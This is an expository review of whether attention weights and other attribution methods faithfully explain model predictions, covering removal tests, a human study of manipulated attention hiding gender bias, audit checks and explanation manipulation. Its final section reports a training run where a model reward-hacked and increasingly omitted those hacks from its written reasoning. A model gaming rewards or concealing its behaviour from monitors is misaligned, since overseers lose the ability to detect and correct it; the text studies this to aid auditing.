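Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The tokens chosen by attention beat the random sets 44.0% to 94.9% of the time, depending on the model and task. They did worse than chance (below 50%) in 4 of the 28 combinations. Tokens chosen by gradients did worse than chance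 in 14, often because gradients ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence highest.

This counts against a general preference for saliency over attention, although Basu and Chakraborty tested only one kind of gradient score. Their results also depend on how one removes a word. When Llama-3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention beat random choice 86.4% of the time under deletion, but 42.6% of the time when they replaced the other tokens with tokens from other texts.

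The vectors that attention weights multiply also make a large difference in ordinary language models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, multiplied each attention weight by the relative length of the token's vector and by how closely the vector's direction matches that of the attention layer's output. They then blanked out the tokens that different measures ranked highest and recorded how much worse four language models predicted text. The raw attention weights were worse at identifying important tokens than any of the three measures that took the vectors into account.

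In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 44.9% of the variation in these contributions for tokens after the first. Adding length raised this to 57.9%, and adding direction instead raised it to 83.4%. For the first token, which often gets a lot of attention but contributes little, attention alone explained 7.9%. The blanking-out test is better evidence because these percentages describe agreement with Cunningham and Muça Cirone's own measure, not with the effect of removal.

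Attention weights may still contain most of the information one needs, if one knows which heads to trust. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football player's field goals by listing their distances. One head gave large weights to the three distances in the source text, while others favoured unrelated passages. When the weights were averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest. Average attention was generally poor at predicting how removing parts of the source text would change this model's answers.

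Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned a coefficient for each head. They took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and fitted the coefficients to the changes in the model's output. On new texts, the weighted attention scores did about as well as methods that perform many removals for every text, and computing them took less than half the time of one forward pass. They tested this on models that nobody had trained to hide anything. Coefficients fitted to an ordinary model could fail on a manipulated one, and refitting them would require new removal tests on that model.

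## What readers concluded, and what an audit can rely on

Low attention on gender words misleads an auditor only if the auditor believes that the attention shading shows which words the model used. Pruthi and colleagues tested this with three graduate students who were proficient in English and did not know about the research.

### The three readers

Each student looked at 150 predictions, 50 from each of three BiLSTM models that label a biography "surgeon" or "physician". One model was trained with ordinary attention, one with Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method, and one with the penalty for attending to gender words. All three were about 96% accurate, and the same architecture is less accurate without the gender words.

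The instructions described the shaded words as the likely reason for the prediction. For each biography, the students said whether they thought the person's gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the shaded words captured what drove the model's predictions. The order of the sets varied between students.

| Attention shown | Predictions marked as influenced by gender | Average trust in the highlighting (1 to 4) |
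|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalty on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three students gave the adversary the lowest possible rating. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the KL term in its training, which pushed all the attention onto a single uninformative word in most biographies. Penalizing attention to gender words leaves the shading on words like "medicine", so the result still looks sensible.

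Each average rating comes from only three answers, so the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 is one point in total. That is too little to tell whether the manipulated shading was less convincing than the original. On the gender question the students agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They most likely all followed the same simple rule, answering yes when a gender word was dark. If so, their 450 answers are not independent and are closer to a single observation about how people read shading.

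The 0% is also weaker evidence of deception than it looks. The "no" option read "I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction", which someone can choose without believing that gender played no part. The answers about the adversary suggest that this wording matters. The students rated its highlighted words as not determining the predictions at all, yet they answered no every time. They can hardly have been persuaded by an explanation they didn't believe, and answered no because they saw no sign of gender. The study also had no set without shading, so the students might have answered no just as often without an explanation.

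The question named gender, which told the students what to look for and may have raised the 66%. That wording also makes the 0% more worrying, because students who were looking for gender bias in a biased model found nothing to object to.

Habacker and colleagues left the human study out of their reproduction because they thought such a small sample added nothing. That is fair if the aim is to measure how often manipulated attention deceives people. The narrower finding, that readers stop suspecting gender when the gender words are no longer shaded, is believable even with three readers.

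In a larger experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) showed film reviews with highlighted words to 200 people online and kept the responses of the 140 who had not rushed or given the same answer throughout. Some reviews carried the model's real label and others the opposite label, each with highlighting that supported the label shown. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's agreement that the label was correct averaged 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the false ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny. This may be partly because many participants didn't read closely, since anyone who reads a film review can usually tell whether it is positive.

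### Who could mislead whom

Pruthi and colleagues were mainly worried about a company that points a regulator to attention weights to justify its model. A software vendor could mislead an employer in the same way. Developers could also mislead themselves if they penalised attention to gender words in good faith, then took the low weights as proof that the bias was gone.

An auditor who receives only shaded texts from the maker has no way to notice any of this. To notice it, the auditor needs to see how the model's predictions respond to gender, which usually means running the model on texts of the auditor's own choosing. Four checks are available, and they need different kinds of access:

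| Check | What the auditor needs | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attention weights | The weights, or shaded texts | Any use of words with low weights |
| Set the weights on gender words to zero | Control of the model's internals | Gender information that the encoder has moved to other words |
| Swap or delete gender words in the text | Permission to run the model on new texts | Names and other stand-ins for gender |
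| Compare error rates for men and women | Predictions, correct answers and each person's gender | Which words caused a difference |

Zeroing the attention weights can be just as misleading as reading them, even though it looks more rigorous. The manipulated BiLSTM lost almost no accuracy when the weights were zeroed, so an auditor who relied on this check would have cleared a model that depended on pronouns.

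Swapping the gender words is a better test. If the model still uses "Ms.", changing it to "Mr." will affect the output, whatever route the information takes. Schneider and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If two inputs differ only in a feature that the explanation leaves out, and the model's decisions differ, then the explanation has hidden something that matters. An unchanged decision doesn't show that the explanation hid nothing, because the rest of the text may have been enough to determine the decision.

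If an auditor swaps only one pronoun in a biography, the prediction may not change, because other pronouns often still reveal the person's gender. Recording the change in the predicted probability is better than counting only changed labels, since a small shift can decide the outcome for a borderline candidate. Swapping pronouns is usually safer than deleting them, because it keeps the text natural.

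Even a careful swap covers only the words on the auditor's list. If "Mary" or "her husband's practice" remains after the swap, the text contains conflicting gender cues, and a model that relies on such phrases could pass. Some auditors therefore vary names as well. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, rebuilt a résumé filter that uses the language model GPT-4.1-nano to select candidates for IT jobs. An earlier study had changed the names on otherwise identical résumés and found that race and gender made a negligible difference. Changing only the names would not detect a model that marks candidates down for attending a women's college or taking a career break.

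Comparing error rates for men and women does not depend on a list of words, so it can reveal harm that comes through words that stand in for the listed ones. The auditor has to compare the rates within each occupation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. A surgeon-or-physician model that relies on gender will tend to misclassify female surgeons and male physicians, so its overall error rates for men and women could be about equal.

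The comparison of error rates is least precise for female surgeons, where it matters most. Pruthi's team had removed nine tenths of their biographies, which probably left only about 30 to 60 among the 5,037 in the test set. An error rate measured on so few people could easily be off by ten percentage points. Even a real gap in error rates does not prove that the model used gender words, because the biographies of men and women may differ in other ways. An auditor should therefore swap the gender words as well as compare error rates, if both are possible.

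### Auditing without running the model

Regulators may not have enough access to test a model by swapping words in its inputs. Rawal and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as letting regulators see a system's outputs on fixed data, but not always letting them obtain predictions for new inputs. With only those outputs, an auditor can compare error rates, but to see the effect of swapping gendered words, they would need two real texts that differ only in gender. Such pairs may not exist. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that give auditors access to the model itself.

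The usual workaround is to train a copy that imitates the system's recorded decisions, then explain the copy. Rawal and colleagues tried this on Amazon's product rankings. Two copies, both 69% accurate, differed in which product features mattered, so a company could dismiss any awkward finding by blaming the choice of copy.

Schneider and colleagues used this variation to check explanations. They trained 35 copies, measured how much their explanations differed, and flagged the maker's explanation if it fell well outside that range. On film reviews, this reliably caught explanations that left out even a small share of the important words. An auditor could try the same with attention, and the manipulated BiLSTM's tiny weights on gender words would stand out. That would justify suspicion but not prove manipulation, because a model that has really stopped using the words can also have low weights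 on them.

### A legal model that comes with a removal test

Researchers still offer attention as an explanation, and sometimes they test it. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues built a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case from its facts. For each law, the model computes three sets of attention weights over the sentences and offers the highest-weighted sentence from each set as the explanation. They mention the dispute over attention but say they found attention useful.

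To support this, Pawar and colleagues removed the highlighted sentences and checked whether the model still predicted the same law. They also tested the model on the highlighted sentences alone. On Indian cases, the model lost 43% of its predictions without the highlighted sentences and kept 70.9% with only those sentences. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the figures were 12.2% and 90.2%. They suggest that removal had less effect on the European cases because those cases are long and repetitive, so other sentences supply the same facts.

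The result for the Indian cases is fairly impressive, since the cases average 57 sentences and each explanation contains at most three. The model's design also helps, because it encodes each sentence separately, so no information passes between sentences before attention. But Pawar and colleagues did not repeat the test with randomly chosen sentences, which makes the 90.2% in particular hard to interpret. If the facts are repetitive, three random sentences might also do quite well.

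An auditor who suspects a hidden use of gender has to remove the suspicious words that are not highlighted. Removing the highlighted words is the wrong test. A manipulated occupation model could pass it, because words like "surgery" are highlighted and do matter. Keeping only the highlighted words is more useful than removing them, since it also removes the gender words, and any predictions that depended on those may change.

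### Are other explanation methods safer?

Saliency methods and LIME may still pick out gender words that receive almost no attention. But a developer who knows which method the auditor will use could design the model to fool that method instead.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) surveyed methods that score each part of an input by its contribution to a prediction. They describe attention as a partial measure at best and report that the main alternatives can also be manipulated. For many networks, a small change to the input can substantially change a gradient-based explanation while leaving the prediction almost the same. These networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient is the function's slope, which can change abruptly across an edge even though the function's value barely changes.

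LIME and SHAP have a different weakness because both run the model on artificially altered inputs. SHAP, for example, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. A model can discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs, which makes the explanation look harmless. The same problem could affect an auditor's word swaps, which is another reason to keep the altered texts natural.

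Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with any such explanation. These include what the method treats as the absence of a feature, whether replacing the model's weights with random numbers changes the explanation, and at least one test of faithfulness. The checklist would help readers interpret honest work, and a faithfulness test based on removal might expose a manipulated model. The random-weights test would not, because manipulated attention also depends on the model's weights. The checklist covers the model's architecture and training data but not the training objective, which contains the penalty.

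Rule of Thumb, the method that Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids artificial inputs. It takes a system's real inputs and outputs and learns to predict the output from random subsets of the features:

$$C(x) \approx F\Big(\sum_{j \in J} f_j(x_j) + G\Big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the system's output for input $x$, $J$ is the subset of features the method may use, and $G$ is the method's estimate before it uses any of them. The function $F$ turns the sum into a probability. The score $f_j(x_j)$ is how much to revise the estimate on learning that feature $j$ has the value $x_j$, and these scores are the explanation.

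Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on models that used race to predict reoffending or gender to approve loans, and that hid this by making irrelevant features look important. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six it did so every time. LIME and SHAP ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations, with one exception, where they still ranked an irrelevant feature first more often.

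That is a strong result against this type of masking, though not a surprising one, since the masking depends on artificial inputs that Rule of Thumb never uses. The method finds features that predict the system's decisions, including features the system never received, so it doesn't measure which features the system relies on. In the résumé experiment, Rawal and colleagues added race, gender and political orientation as extra features and found that they had little predictive value, in line with the earlier test that varied names. The method is useful to an auditor worried about stand-ins, because gender would get a high score even if the system had inferred it from hobbies. But gender could also get a high score because it correlates with a legitimate qualification, so a high score would be a reason to run a swap test and could not replace one.

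### Pressure on what people read

Penalising a model's explanation can unintentionally have a similar effect outside attention. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Reward hacking is when a model gets a good score without properly doing the task.

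According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

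This was one small run, not part of the training of any released model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and there the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change in the first run.

This closely resembles the attention experiment in one respect, which is that training put pressure on something people read as an explanation while still rewarding the underlying behaviour. Gender words still improved accuracy, and shortcuts presumably still earned a good score, so the easiest adjustment was to change the explanation.

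The two cases differ in other respects. Pruthi and colleagues designed their penalty to hide particular words, and it removed nearly all the attention on them. Google's penalty was accidental and had a much weaker effect, with the model still mentioning almost two thirds of its hacks at the end of the run. Attention weights are numbers inside a single prediction, whereas written reasoning is text that the model goes on to use, so leaving something out of it may make a hard task harder. A low attention weight is an accurate measure of one step in the computation, even though people misread it, while reasoning that leaves out a shortcut is an incomplete account of what the model did. Google could detect the hacks that the model didn't mention because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.
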